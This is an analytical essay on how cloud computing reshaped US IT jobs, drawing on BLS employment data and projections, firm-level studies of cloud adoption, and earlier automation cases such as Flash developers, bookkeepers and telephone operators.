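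The break affects estimates of how much developer employment grew between 2015 and 2019. Growth was 24% if the 2015 figure already included testers. If it included none, and testers made up a tenth of the 2019 total as they did in 2025, growth was about 11%. The survey's methods have also changed. BLS now uses a model to fill in data for establishments it did not observe, and each estimate pools three years of responses, so sudden changes show up late.

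The job title in the administrators' row does not change in this way. The number of administrators rose by 29% between 2006 and 2015, then fell by 16% by 2025. The 5% drop between 2015 and 2019 is well outside the sampling error, which is below 1% for each estimate. Even so, the US had about 9% more administrators in 2025 than in 2006. Because total employment grew, their share of all jobs fell more steeply after 2015, from 2.7 per thousand to 2.0.

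A likely reason for the early rise is that moving to the cloud took a lot of work, and most companies ran their old systems alongside the cloud for years. Fisher (2011), in *The cloud rains new job opportunities on tech workers*, quoted the chief information officer of a staffing firm who had seen a double-digit increase in requests for systems administrators and network architects since the previous December. Many clients wanted to build private clouds on their own machines. An executive at a cloud provider told Fisher that the specialty most in demand was connecting a company's internal systems to outside ones. Demand for this kind of work falls once companies finish the move.

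Occupations at the higher layer grew throughout this period, so the work did not simply disappear along with the administrators' jobs. Between 2015 and 2025, administrators lost about 60,000 jobs, while network architects gained about 33,000 and security analysts about 102,000. The growth in security jobs also had causes other than the cloud, including increases in attacks and regulation.

Pay followed the same pattern. The average annual wage across all US jobs rose by 44% between May 2015 and May 2025, from $48,320 to $69,770. Average pay for developers and security analysts rose almost as much, by about 42%, but administrators' average pay rose by only 26%, from $82,200 to $103,680.

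The number of administrators fell, and so did their relative pay, which is hard to reconcile with a hopeful account of the cloud. If the cloud had removed only the easy tasks and left the expert ones, Autor and Thompson's model would predict fewer administrators with higher relative pay, as happened to accounting clerks. One explanation is that the cloud also took over expert tasks, such as keeping a large database running, and took over enough of them to shrink the occupation. Another is that the best-paid administrators moved up and took new titles, which lowered the average pay of those who kept the old one. Both explanations would produce the same employment and pay figures, even though the first is bad for administrators and the second is good for many of them.

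### The long decline of the computer programmer

The number of computer programmers was falling before the move to the cloud. BLS counted 431,640 in May 2003 and 396,020 three years later, a decline of nearly 3% a year. The number fell by a little over 3% a year from 2006 to 2015 and about 9% a year from 2015 to 2019. By May 2019, two years before the first widely used AI autocomplete tool for code, there were half as many programmers as in 2006. The number has kept falling since, but AI cannot account for the whole decline.

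The job title "programmer" covers a narrower job than most people would guess. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2006* describes programmers as converting project specifications and statements of problems into detailed flow charts, and then into code. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's three layers, this work is almost entirely execution.

Vault, a career guide, attributes the decline to technology that removes routine programming, to outsourcing overseas, and to computer users who can write their own programs. These causes are plausible, but a career guide is weak evidence for them. Only the first and last involve automation, since offshoring would reduce the US count even if no tool had improved. The cloud is at most a minor cause, because the decline started before it and barely sped up in the cloud's first nine years.

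Changing job titles probably explain some of the shift from programmers to developers as well. Between 2006 and 2015, the US lost about 107,000 programmer jobs and gained about 337,000 developer jobs, and programmers fell from a third of the two groups combined to a fifth. An employer who asks programmers to talk to users and design features, as well as write the code, has reason to report them as developers in the next survey. This raises the developer count just as hiring a new graduate as a developer does.

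Software work as a whole did move up a layer, and there was much more of it. The two occupations together grew from 1.2 million jobs in 2006 to 1.43 million in 2015, and neither count depends on the 2018 codes. Optimists about AI are right to say that this happened, but at the time a person still had to write the code at the higher layer. A coding agent can now do much of that.

### Who does the administrators' old work

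BLS attributes the decline in administrators to three changes. Software developers who do DevOps perform some of the administrators' work, companies that sell networks as a service perform some, and administrators are automating routine tasks themselves. These changes match the three possible outcomes for the British firm's staff in 2009. BLS does not estimate how much of the work each change accounts for.

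The provider's share of the work probably did not create many new jobs for administrators. Of the 331,500 administrators BLS counted in 2024, only 8% worked in the information sector, which includes telecoms, publishing and other industries as well as data-centre and hosting companies. Those companies therefore employed about 27,000 administrators at most. Schools and universities employed 12% of all administrators, and firms that design computer systems for others employed 17%. Cloud companies employ people to run their machines, often under other titles, but their business depends on a few people looking after many servers.

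Job advertisements give some idea of what happened to the rest. John Rofrano, a senior engineer at IBM quoted by The Stack, sees advertisements for "DevOps engineers" that describe an administrator's job with some automation added, namely running the pipelines that test and release software and scripting the deployment of infrastructure. He thinks most of these descriptions would still fit if the title were changed back to "system administrator". On this view, DevOps is something a whole organisation does, and one person can't be hired to do it.

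If Rofrano is right, some of the decline in administrators is only relabelling, though the new title pays more. The Stack, citing the jobs site Indeed, gives average pay as $119,082 for a DevOps engineer and $73,795 for a systems administrator, a gap of 61%. This exaggerates the difference, because the BLS median for administrators was $96,800 in May 2024, and the DevOps figure is only 23% higher than that. Some of the remaining gap must reflect programming skill, since an employer has little reason to pay more for the same work under a new name.

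The skills required for cloud jobs also kept changing after people had moved into them. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, analyzed millions of job postings from 2017 and 2024 (CIO Dive, 2024). The share of postings for cloud technicians that mentioned skills in Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but no other provider's fell from 51% in 2017 to 29% in July 2024. Over the same period, the share that mentioned Microsoft's Azure rose from 21% to 34%, and the share that required more than one provider's technology rose by six percentage points.

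Among job advertisements that specified a single cloud provider, an administrator who retrained on AWS in 2017 would have matched half that year but fewer than a third in 2024. People who understood networks and operating systems in general could presumably learn a second provider faster than the first. But part of what people learn at a higher layer is one company's product, and the value of that knowledge depends on the company's market share. Employers new to the cloud still asked for AWS in more than three out of five postings. The postings don't show who was hired.

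### Projections to 2035

BLS publishes ten-year employment projections every year, and the table compares the 2023–33 round with the latest, released in August 2026. Unlike the survey, the projections include the self-employed, so their starting numbers are somewhat higher.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
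| Systems administrators | −2.6% | 323,600 | 310,400 | −4.1% |
| Database administrators | +8.2% | 75,000 | 74,900 | −0.1% |
| Database architects | +10.8% | 69,500 | 76,000 | +9.4% |
| Network architects | +13.4% | 181,800 | 195,800 | +7.7% |
| Information security analysts | +32.7% | 192,900 | 233,400 | +21.0% |
| Computer programmers | −9.6% | 110,800 | 102,700 | −7.3% |
| Software developers | +17.9% | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | +10.2% |

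BLS first projected a decline for administrators in its 2023–33 round, after projecting 2% growth in the previous one. In the 2024–34 round, it projected a 4% decline, from 331,500 jobs to 317,700. The 2025–35 projections show nearly the same percentage decline from a base about 8,000 jobs lower.

The two database occupations provide the closest test in these figures of whether workers move up a layer. Both work with the same technology, and in May 2025 they were almost the same size, with about 70,000 administrators and 67,000 architects. Architects design databases, and administrators keep them running, which is the work a managed service takes over. Two years ago BLS expected both occupations to grow at similar rates, but it now expects no growth for administrators and 9% for architects. Architects also earn 31% more, an average of $144,440 against $110,090. However, even if database administrators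 filled all of the roughly 6,500 new architect jobs, only one administrator in twelve would move up.

In *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS describes these projections as a scenario in which productivity grows as it has in the past and the economy is at full employment, so they should not be read as a forecast of what AI will do. BLS adjusts for new technology only where the evidence of a lasting change is convincing. It warns that its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than before. It also recommends paying more attention to the direction and relative size of the changes than to exact values. Read that way, the projections point fairly clearly to less work running systems and more work designing and securing them.

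IDC forecast much larger changes. Based on its 2023 census of IT roles worldwide, it predicted that between 2022 and 2027 the number of systems administrators would fall by 7.8% a year, or a third over the five years, and the number of IT operations staff by 8.2% a year. It predicted annual growth of 17.9% for people who automate data handling and 20.1% for those who do the same for machine learning, both from small starting numbers. DevOps would also grow, but more slowly than it might have, because platform engineers would take over some of its functions.

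This estimate comes from a market-research firm that sells such reports to the technology industry. In BLS data, the number of US administrators fell by about 2% a year between May 2019 and May 2025, a quarter of the rate IDC forecast. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since IDC's is worldwide and defines roles by the work people do. A person who starts writing deployment scripts might leave IDC's administrator category while their employer still reports them to BLS as an administrator. That could explain some of the fourfold difference, but probably not all of it.

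### How the early forecasts turned out

Some forecasts about cloud jobs from the early 2010s can now be checked, and the gloomiest was badly wrong. TechRadar reported that many research organisations expected technology-specific roles, such as in-house administrators and data-centre managers, to shrink by up to 75% by 2015. Instead, the US had more administrators in May 2015 than in any of the other three years in the survey table.

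The same article cited a forecast that the cloud would create nearly 14 million jobs worldwide by the end of 2014. The forecast came from a study commissioned by Microsoft, which was selling cloud services. Occupational counts can't be used to check it, because they don't show how many jobs of all kinds would not have existed without the cloud.

Fisher's 2011 article took the middle position that the cloud would change the skills employers wanted more than it would remove jobs. Its sources, a staffing firm and a cloud provider, both stood to gain from this view, but their prediction was roughly right for the next few years. It was less accurate for the years after that, when the number of administrators fell. The sources based their prediction partly on companies needing people to build private clouds, a need that was always likely to be temporary.

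The official forecast is the most useful one to check because it includes a number for each occupation. The table compares the 2010 to 2020 projections in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by occupation* with the May 2019 survey, the last before the pandemic.

| Occupation | 2010 | Projected for 2020 | Survey, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems administrators | 347,200 | 443,800 | 354,450 |
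| Database administrators | 110,800 | 144,800 | 125,460 (with architects) |
| Computer programmers | 363,100 | 406,800 | 199,540 |
| Software developers | 913,100 | 1,183,900 | 1,406,870 (with testers) |
| All computer occupations | 3,426,000 | 4,184,700 | 4,358,410 |

BLS's projection of total computing employment was within about 4% of the actual figure, but its projections for individual occupations were less accurate. It expected the number of administrators to grow by 28% and the number of programmers by 12%, but administrators increased by only about 2% and programmers fell by nearly half. It underestimated the number of developers, even after subtracting a tenth of the 2019 figure to account for testers. It also expected security analysts, web developers and network architects to hold a combined 367,900 jobs by 2020, but their employment was already within 2% of that number by May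 2015.

The 2010 projection for administrators was 25% too high. The missing self-employed can't explain this error, because in 2025 they and other differences between the two series added only about 3% to the number of administrators. The one-year difference in dates can't explain it either, since the number of administrators was falling by then. BLS had assumed that each occupation would continue roughly as before, and it missed a shift from running systems to building them that was already under way.

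A college that opened systems administration courses because of the 2010 projections would have trained students for a field that was expected to add nearly 100,000 jobs, most of which never appeared. A forecast for computing as a whole would have been accurate but of little help to those students. The same caution applies to the 2035 projections, which come from the same agency and use the same basic method.

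### Following people instead of titles

Employment counts by job title can't show whether administrators became DevOps engineers, did the same work under a new title, or left. The total can change little even when many people move in and out.

In its 2024–34 projections, BLS expected the number of administrators to fall by 13,800. It also expected about 14,300 openings a year, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working. If employers fill all 143,000 openings over the decade and still end up with 13,800 fewer administrators, about 157,000 people must leave. That is equal to nearly half of the 331,500 administrators employed in 2024, and about eleven times the number of jobs lost.

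Job growth in related occupations doesn't show whether administrators moved up or were replaced, either. Security analysts and network architects gained 135,000 jobs between 2015 and 2025, while administrators lost 60,000, so every displaced administrator could have moved into one of the new jobs. BLS lists network architect as a normal promotion for a network administrator. But graduates and developers could also have filled all of the new jobs.

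Personal accounts have the opposite weakness. The Stack quotes people on a Reddit forum who moved from systems administration to DevOps. One wrote that good administrators are invited to join the DevOps team, and another said this had happened to them and that the pay was "on another level". There is no reason to doubt them, but people who left computing altogether are unlikely to post in a forum for administrators.

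Records that follow the same person from job to job could answer the question, though each kind has gaps. Online résumés give titles and dates, but people who leave a field often stop updating them. Payroll and tax records cover nearly everyone and include pay, but in the US they mostly leave out occupation. Surveys that return to the same households ask about occupation but include only a few administrators. A study would also need pay and some description of the work, because job titles alone wouldn't distinguish Rofrano's relabelled administrator from one who had moved up. It would have to start with everyone who was an administrator in about 2010 and trace them forwards, because tracing today's DevOps engineers back would miss the administrators who never made the move.

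## Studies of firms that adopted cloud computing

Researchers can use company records to see whether firms that moved to the cloud grew, shrank or reorganised, but not to follow an administrator from one employer to the next. Firms that moved were already different from those that didn't, so a simple comparison would credit the cloud with advantages its users already had. In the French surveys used in *Scaling Up to the Cloud* (Caldarola and Fontanelli, 2024), cloud users averaged 941 employees in 2018 and non-users 182. Information and communication technology (ICT) staff worked 8.5% of all hours at the users and 2.6% at the non-users.

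### Cheaper computing and cheaper experiments

Caldarola and Fontanelli report that high prices kept most firms off the cloud until the early 2010s, and they cite Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, among others, on how far prices then fell. Cheaper computing lets firms charge less for what they make with it, and the effect on jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand. Renting computing would help new firms even if it cost as much in total as buying the hardware, because they can pay as they go.

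Suppose, for example, that a start-up needs $500,000 of computing and has a one in ten chance of success, in which case it would be worth $3 million. If the start-up had to buy servers upfront, an investor would have to spend $500,000 for an expected return of $300,000, and would decline. If the start-up could rent computing, the investor could pay $50,000 for a trial and the other $450,000 only if customers liked the product. The expected cost would fall to $95,000, so the investor would agree.

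Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that cloud services such as Amazon's changed venture capital by making it cheaper for start-ups to experiment. Some of the resulting jobs don't last, since nine out of ten of the new firms in the example fail.

Renting servers also lets a successful firm grow quickly. *Cloud computing and firm growth* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, 2020) mentions Animoto, an online service that went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days after it launched on Facebook. No administrator could have ordered and installed that many machines in time. The cloud therefore removed the installation work and also allowed some businesses that could not have existed while people had to do it.

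### Young firms grew and older firms closed sites

In the final version of their paper, published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, DeStefano and colleagues studied 8,251 UK firms in 2008, 2013 and 2015. A quarter of the firms were ten years old or younger in 2008. To isolate the effect of the cloud, they used an instrument, something that changes a firm's chance of adopting the cloud but does not affect its growth in any other way.

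The instrument for cloud adoption was fibre broadband, which made uploads fast enough for firms to work in the cloud. Telephone exchanges received fibre at different times between 2009 and 2014, and connection speeds fell from about 80 megabits per second at 200 metres from the street cabinet to about 17 at 2,000 metres. Two similar firms could therefore have very different connections because of where engineers had put telephone exchanges, some of them in the 19th century. Fibre at the local exchange raised a firm's probability of adopting the cloud by about ten percentage points, and each extra kilometre from the exchange lowered it by about three.

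Cloud adoption raised employment at young firms by an estimated 14.3% a year over the seven years, compared with average growth of 6.4% a year among young firms in the sample. The 95% confidence interval for the effect, calculated from the published standard error, is about 5% to 25% a year, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The average young firm had fewer than 20 employees, so these percentages represent small numbers of people at each firm.

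Fast broadband might help a firm in ways unrelated to the cloud. DeStefano and colleagues found little sign that fibre led firms to buy more PCs or sell more online. Employment also didn't grow when fibre reached firms more than a kilometre from the exchange, where it was hardly faster than the old broadband. These checks are fairly convincing, but the estimate applies only to firms that adopted the cloud because fibre arrived, and those firms may have had the most to gain. An ordinary regression, which includes all adopters but is less able to rule out other causes, estimates an effect of only about 5% a year for young firms.

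The study found no significant effect on employment at older firms, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the confidence interval runs from a quarter fewer jobs to about 70% more over the seven years. The 2020 version had reported significant growth of 15% a year for older firms and 28% for young ones. Part of the difference arises because the earlier version divided seven-year growth by seven, whereas compounding the same estimates gives about 11% and 17% a year. The earlier version also set the cut-off for young firms at five years instead of ten and used a different comparison group. Both versions found growth at young firms, but the result for older firms depends on these choices.

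Older firms that adopted the cloud closed more sites and opened fewer, and their average employee ended up working about 19 kilometres farther from headquarters. In a separate 1% sample of UK workers, people at sites using the cloud were more likely to move to another site within the same firm, mostly between branches. The study does not report whether the people who moved were IT staff or what they did after the move.

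The employment figures have the same gap, because they include everyone on the payroll. A young firm that grows from 20 staff to 50 but lets its only systems administrator go appears in the data as a success. The growth estimates can't show whether administrators moved up a layer of abstraction, or even whether adopters employed more or fewer of them.

### What happened to spending on equipment

Investment figures are indirect evidence about maintenance work, since firms with fewer machines on their premises usually have less of it. UK firms that adopted the cloud cut their IT investment per employee by 42%. The fall was 48% at older firms, while young firms showed no significant change. The cloud seems to have helped older firms save on equipment and young firms grow.

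A firm can invest less without spending less on IT, because it may rent servers instead of buying them, and accountants record the rent as a running cost. It may also keep investing in software. In the 2020 version of their paper, DeStefano and colleagues found no significant change in the share of costs that adopters spent on computer services, although that category covers much more than the cloud.

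National ICT investment also fell in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 3.5% of GDP in 2001 to 2.7% in 2014. Niebel and Schomburg (2024), in *Cloud computing ICT investments and productivity*, suggest the cloud as one possible cause. It can't have been the main cause throughout, because for most of those years few firms used it.

### Small firms and the staff they employed

Caldarola and Fontanelli compared French firms by size instead of age. They combined the 2016 and 2018 rounds of a national survey, each covering about 9,000 firms, with company accounts and payroll records. They then compared the five-year sales growth of cloud users and non-users, allowing for each firm's age, capital, industry and earlier share of ICT staff. Cloud users outgrew non-users by about 15% among small firms (the 10th percentile of sales), 12% at the median and 6% among large firms (the 90th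 percentile).

The extra advantage for small firms came entirely from finished software, such as accounting or customer-records programs that staff use over the internet, and not from rented storage or computing power. It appeared only at firms that already used other digital technologies. A small firm can rent an accounting system quickly, but someone still has to connect it to the firm's other systems and change how the office works.

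Caldarola and Fontanelli also used payroll records to examine occupations. Firms that rented software, particularly small ones, shifted towards ICT, managerial and intermediate jobs and away from manual and clerical ones. This is the most direct firm-level evidence that work moved up a layer of abstraction. The shift towards ICT jobs is a little surprising, because rented software leaves a customer's IT staff with the least to maintain, and one might expect these firms to need fewer of them.

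However, the shift is in shares of the workforce, so a firm that loses ten clerks and hires nobody also ends up with a larger share of ICT staff. The ICT category includes developers, database administrators and technicians, so its share would stay the same if a firm replaced a technician with a developer. The growing share of managers could consist of promoted clerks or graduates hired from outside.

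*Cloud Computing and Firm Productivity*, a working paper on US public companies, measures cloud investment by firms' demand for workers with cloud skills. It finds that adoption raised sales by about 6.9% in the long run, and that the effect grew over time. Hiring is a useful measure because few companies publish what they spend on the cloud, but it is likely to count companies that retrained their own administrators and advertised no cloud jobs as non-adopters. Those companies are the most relevant to whether the same people moved up a layer of abstraction.

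### Jobs at competitors and cloud providers

DeStefano and colleagues used their UK estimates to calculate how much the cloud raised employment nationally. The fibre rollout made the average young firm 13 percentage points more likely to use the cloud. They estimate that this raised employment at young firms by 32 percentage points between 2008 and 2015, and total UK employment by about four percentage points. They describe the figures as approximate because the calculation leaves out effects on the rest of the economy.

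Those effects could be large. Suppose two shops have 20 employees each, and one adopts the cloud and wins customers from the other. The adopter grows to 25 employees and its rival shrinks to 15. A study that compares them would find that the cloud added ten jobs, because it counts the rival's losses as part of the adopter's gain, when five jobs moved between the shops and total employment stayed the same. An instrument doesn't solve this problem, because the rival would have lost customers however the adopter came to use the cloud.

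Competition of this kind probably happened to some extent. Caldarola and Fontanelli report that French industries with more cloud use were less dominated by large firms. We would expect this correlation if small firms were taking business from large ones, but also if they were only finding new customers.

These studies also leave out jobs at cloud providers, because the people who look after a firm's rented servers are on the provider's payroll, perhaps in another country. Counting them would add some jobs, but probably not many, because providers need few people per server.

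### How long firms took to learn

Romanko (2021) also found that productivity rose only after a delay, because firms had to learn how to use the cloud. *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of that learning, using records from over a billion virtual servers that nearly 100,000 firms rented from one global provider. Two of its four authors work for Microsoft, which sells cloud services, although the paper's finding that customers waste much of what they rent is unfavorable to the industry.

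The study measures efficiency as the computing a firm needed divided by the computing it paid for. The unit is the core-hour, one processor core for one hour. A 2024 version, *Firm Productivity and Learning in the Digital Economy*, gives an example with three jobs:

| Job | Server rented | Core-hours paid for | Peak use | Core-hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cores for 10 hours | 20 | none | 0 |
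| 2 | 4 cores for 5 hours | 20 | 1 core | 10 (on a 2-core server) |
| 3 | 8 cores for 10 hours | 80 | 6 cores | 80 |

The firm paid for 120 core-hours and needed 90, so its efficiency was 75%. Job 3 counts as fully efficient even though two cores were always idle, because the next smaller server had only four cores. The researchers also judged each server by its busiest moments over seven days, so a quiet night did not count as waste. Even by this lenient standard, the average firm's efficiency was 60%.

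Firms that joined in mid-2022 became 33% more efficient in their first year. Over the same twelve months, firms that had joined a year earlier improved by 4.1%, those that had joined two years earlier improved by 1.4%, and those that had joined three years earlier did not improve. Efficiency leveled off after about four years, at about 44% above where it began, and three-quarters of that improvement came in the first year.

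These figures cover only firms that stayed, using the cloud in every month of the year. Firms with below-average efficiency were 60% more likely to leave. Some firms had probably used another provider before, in which case they had been learning for longer than it appears.

Firms learned more slowly in the cloud than in other kinds of production. In earlier studies that Brand and colleagues cite, a car plant finished learning to build a new model in eight weeks, and new shipyards in the Second World War took about two years. Brand and colleagues attribute the slower pace to the number of changes the cloud requires across a firm. Engineers have to learn which of hundreds of types of server suits each job, and managers have to track spending by engineers who never see the bill. More efficient firms were better at both. They used a wider range of servers and had a 37% chance of shutting down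 a permanently idle server on its first idle day, compared with 18% at less efficient firms.

Firms also found it hard to pass on what they had learned to new divisions. When a new division of an experienced firm started using the cloud, it was 34% less efficient than the firm's established divisions, and it took a year to close about two-thirds of the gap. If the knowledge had been easy to write down, or if one central expert could have supplied it, new divisions should have started much closer to the others. Experienced divisions were only 16.5% less efficient with an unfamiliar type of server than with their usual ones, so people who had already worked with the cloud could apply some of their experience to a new product.

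This looks a lot like learning on the job, but the study had data on servers, not staff. Administrators may have learned to manage rented machines, or firms may have hired people who already knew how. Firms could also have turned on tools that add and remove servers automatically, or brought in consultants. The market for this kind of consulting was $17.6 billion in 2022. New divisions started slowly, which suggests that buying expertise was not enough by itself, though it may explain part of the improvement.

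The learning saved money, whoever did it. A firm that starts at 45% efficiency and improves by a third reaches 60%, which cuts its computing bill for the same work by a quarter. These savings give an employer a reason to pay someone to watch the servers, at least until an automatic tool can do it equally well.

The four-year figure is not an estimate of how long an administrator needs to retrain. Brand and colleagues note that studies of individual workers find shorter learning periods, and that learning seems to take longer in larger groups. An administrator might understand a cloud service within months while the employer is still working out who approves the spending. But if most of the skill comes from practice, keeping the job through the first year matters a great deal, because it lets an administrator learn while being paid. Anyone who leaves when the old servers are retired has to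 persuade another employer to provide that practice.

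## Workers and occupations in earlier waves of automation

Researchers know more about some older waves of automation than about the cloud because they followed the same workers for years afterwards. They did this for telephone operators and for developers who used Flash, a discontinued web technology. The evidence on early programming languages, spreadsheets and cloth-making consists mainly of aggregate figures and recollections, which are better evidence about the work than about the workers.

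### Languages for people who could not program

In 1954 an IBM team led by John Backus predicted that its planned language, FORTRAN, would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. Many programmers disliked the idea, and Backus later described them as a priesthood guarding mysteries too complex for ordinary people. But they soon adopted FORTRAN. IBM released it in 1957, and a survey of 26 computer installations the following spring found that more than half used it for most of their problems.

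The committee that designed COBOL in 1959 built the language from English words so that managers could read programs too. A payroll program could contain the line MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY, which anyone can follow. But that line doesn't specify which rate applies to a clerk promoted on a Wednesday, or to a night shift that runs into a public holiday. Companies hired programmers to find all these cases and decide how to handle each one.

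Many scientists and engineers learned FORTRAN and wrote their own software, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people outside the profession never came to do this is too strong in this case. Some programming was no longer done by professional programmers, but the profession still grew as computers spread.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, gave the best-known explanation in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). Essential complexity comes from the problem itself, including its rules, its data and how they interact. Much of it exists because software has to fit laws, institutions and other systems that people designed without a common plan. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as having to remember which memory location holds the hourly rate. Brooks credited high-level languages with making programmers at least five times as productive by removing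 accidental complexity. A fivefold gain would mean that accidental work had taken up about 80% of their time, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. A further tenfold gain by the same means would require accidental work to take up 90% of the time programmers still spent, and Brooks doubted that it did.

Brooks's distinction describes where the difficulty comes from but leaves open who can deal with it. No compiler could notice the missing payroll rule, so a person had to. A coding agent that reads the employment contract and asks about the holiday shift is doing essential work in his sense. Brooks explains well why better notation didn't replace programmers, but his explanation doesn't apply to a tool that also does some of the design.

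### Flash developers after 2010

Flash was a set of Adobe tools for making web games, advertisements and applications, and it took months or years to learn. In April 2010 Steve Jobs announced that Apple would not support Flash on the iPhone or iPad. *The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020) uses records from a large online freelance marketplace to examine what happened to workers who had specialised in Flash.

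The number of Flash jobs advertised there fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015. Hourly pay for the remaining Flash work nevertheless stayed flat, and the number of applicants per job hardly changed. Developers left Flash and newcomers avoided it, so the supply of workers shrank about as fast as the number of jobs.

Horton and Tambe then matched 1,397 Flash developers with 1,342 others who had similar pay, hours and experience but had never used Flash on the site. After the announcement, the Flash developers' hourly pay across all their work did not fall relative to the matched group, but their hours fell by about 10% in the months when they worked. The estimated fall in hours for someone who had worked only in Flash is about 20%. With flat hourly pay, earnings fall by the same percentages. The gap in hours showed no sign of closing within two years. The Flash developers were no more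 likely than the others to leave the marketplace, though the data don't cover any work they did elsewhere.

The oldest third of developers, measured by time since leaving school, lost both pay and hours, while the youngest third, if anything, gained. Younger developers also began asking for more money to work in Flash than in other technologies. The 2025 version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* explains this as compensation for a lost benefit, because freelancers had accepted Flash projects partly to build a skill, and that skill no longer had a future.

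Flash developers who already knew HTML5, the main alternative, worked more hours than those who didn't, and those who knew C++ or Java earned more per hour. Developers whose other skills were mostly in Adobe products lost hours. In a 2017 survey of 186 former Flash developers, respondents said they learned mostly by taking paid projects in the skill they wanted to acquire, sometimes at a lower rate, and they rated this well above books and classes. All of them were still active on the site, so the survey left out anyone who had stopped working there.

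Staying with an old technology can be a reasonable choice late in a career. MIT IDE's *The Case for Technological Reskilling* (2020) notes that programmers of ageing systems, such as those written in COBOL, may earn relatively high pay for years. Agrawal, Kim and Tambe (2026), in *From Mainframes to Machine Learning*, find that skill shortages are high when a technology is new, fall as firms and workers adjust, and rise again once it becomes a legacy technology. The later shortage benefits the few remaining specialists, but only if they stop working before the systems are retired.

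Flash is an imperfect precedent for automation because Apple's decision ended the technology, and no tool took over the developers' tasks. Most of the developers switched to another way of building the same kinds of product. The study is good evidence that skilled workers can change skills quickly when plenty of similar work is available, and weaker evidence that they can move up a layer of abstraction.

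### How fast technical skills lose value

Skills commonly become obsolete in computing, and Flash was an extreme case. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared the skills that employers listed in more than 22 million US job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and either had not existed in 2007 or had become 20 times as frequent. By that definition, 47% of computing and mathematical jobs required at least one new skill in 2019, compared with 29% of all jobs and less than 20% in fields such as education and law. About 16% of the computing advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019.

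In their model, a worker's pay depends on how much they learn on the job and how much of their skill becomes obsolete. Someone starts with skill H, learns an amount a, and then loses a share Δ of the total because the tasks have changed, which leaves (H + a)(1 − Δ). Suppose H is 100 and a is 10. If 5% of the tasks change, the worker ends up with 104.5, more than they started with. If 15% change, they end up with 93.5, less than they started with, despite having learned just as much.

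Earnings data fit this fairly well. Computer science and engineering graduates earn about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers and about 33% more at age 50. Their pay still rises with age, but other graduates partly catch up. Deming and Noray acknowledge that differences in career ladders could explain some of this narrowing. Most of their earnings data also compare people of different ages instead of following the same people over time.

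Many of these graduates also leave technical work. At age 26, 59% of them have computing or engineering jobs, but at 50 only 41% do. A rise in non-technical management jobs accounts for almost all of the drop. Managers decide what other people build, so this is in one sense a move up a layer, and no single tool causes it. But the shift takes about 25 years and involves fewer than one graduate in five.

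### Bookkeepers and weavers

Before the first popular electronic spreadsheet, VisiCalc, went on sale in 1979, changing one figure in a paper budget meant recalculating by hand every total that depended on it. In 2015 NPR's *Planet Money* reported that the US had about 400,000 fewer bookkeepers and accounting clerks than in 1980, and about 600,000 more accountants. Once recalculation took almost no effort, a client could ask what would happen if interest rates rose by one point, then by two. Accountants and financial analysts had more of these questions to answer, while spreadsheets did the arithmetic that had filled a clerk's day.

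Computers had similar effects well beyond accounting. Bessen's earlier study of narrowly defined occupations since 1980, *How computer automation affects occupations*, found that those using computers grew faster, even when much of their work was routine. But they grew partly by taking work from other occupations, and the new skills were costly to learn.

Higher-level jobs multiplied after the spreadsheet arrived, as they did with cloud computing, but the employment totals don't show who got them. A bookkeeper who wanted one of the new accounting jobs usually needed a degree. However, Autor and Thompson found that the clerks who remained earned more.

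Cloth is the best example of demand outpacing automation for a long time and then levelling off. Bessen describes how machines removed most of the labour needed to spin and weave a given amount of cloth during the 19th century. Cloth became so much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it, that textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people had plenty of clothes and cloth already had many other uses, so further price cuts increased sales only slightly. Steel and cars followed a similar path.

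A drop in the price elasticity of demand below 1 was enough to make jobs start falling, even without any change in the machines. For software, the elasticity still seems to be above 1. Bessen puts the growth of software output at about 9.3% a year, while output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. These figures don't rule out a later fall in jobs, since textile makers in 1900 could have produced equally reassuring ones.

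Textile employment grew over a century, which spans several working lives, so its growth is poor evidence of what happened to any one weaver. In Britain, power looms ruined handloom weavers during the same decades that the mills were hiring.

### Telephone operators

In 1920 about one in 25 young, white, American-born working women in the US was a telephone operator, connecting calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T installed mechanical switches and dial telephones in more than half of its network, one city at a time, replacing most of the local operators there. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares operators in cities that had switched to dial with operators in cities that hadn't yet.

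Following the women from one census to the next was hard because many changed their names at marriage. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees compiled online by amateur genealogists to link about 27,000 operators, roughly one in six of the original group, to their census records ten years later. People mostly research their own ancestors, so women who never had children are probably harder to find, and these may have been the women who depended most on the job. The researchers reweighted the sample to correct for differences they could observe.

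A decade later, operators in the cities that switched were eight percentage points less likely than those elsewhere to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were about seven points less likely to be working. Women who still worked were about ten points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations typically paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have held.

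Some higher-level work remained. Long-distance, information and emergency calls still needed operators, preferably experienced ones, and the new switches needed technicians. But the technicians tended to be men, and the move to dial raised an operator's chance of having another kind of job in the telephone industry by only about one percentage point. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, published in 1933, 18 were back with the telephone company after a year and 33 worked in other industries, many of them for lower pay. The other 27 had neither kind of job.

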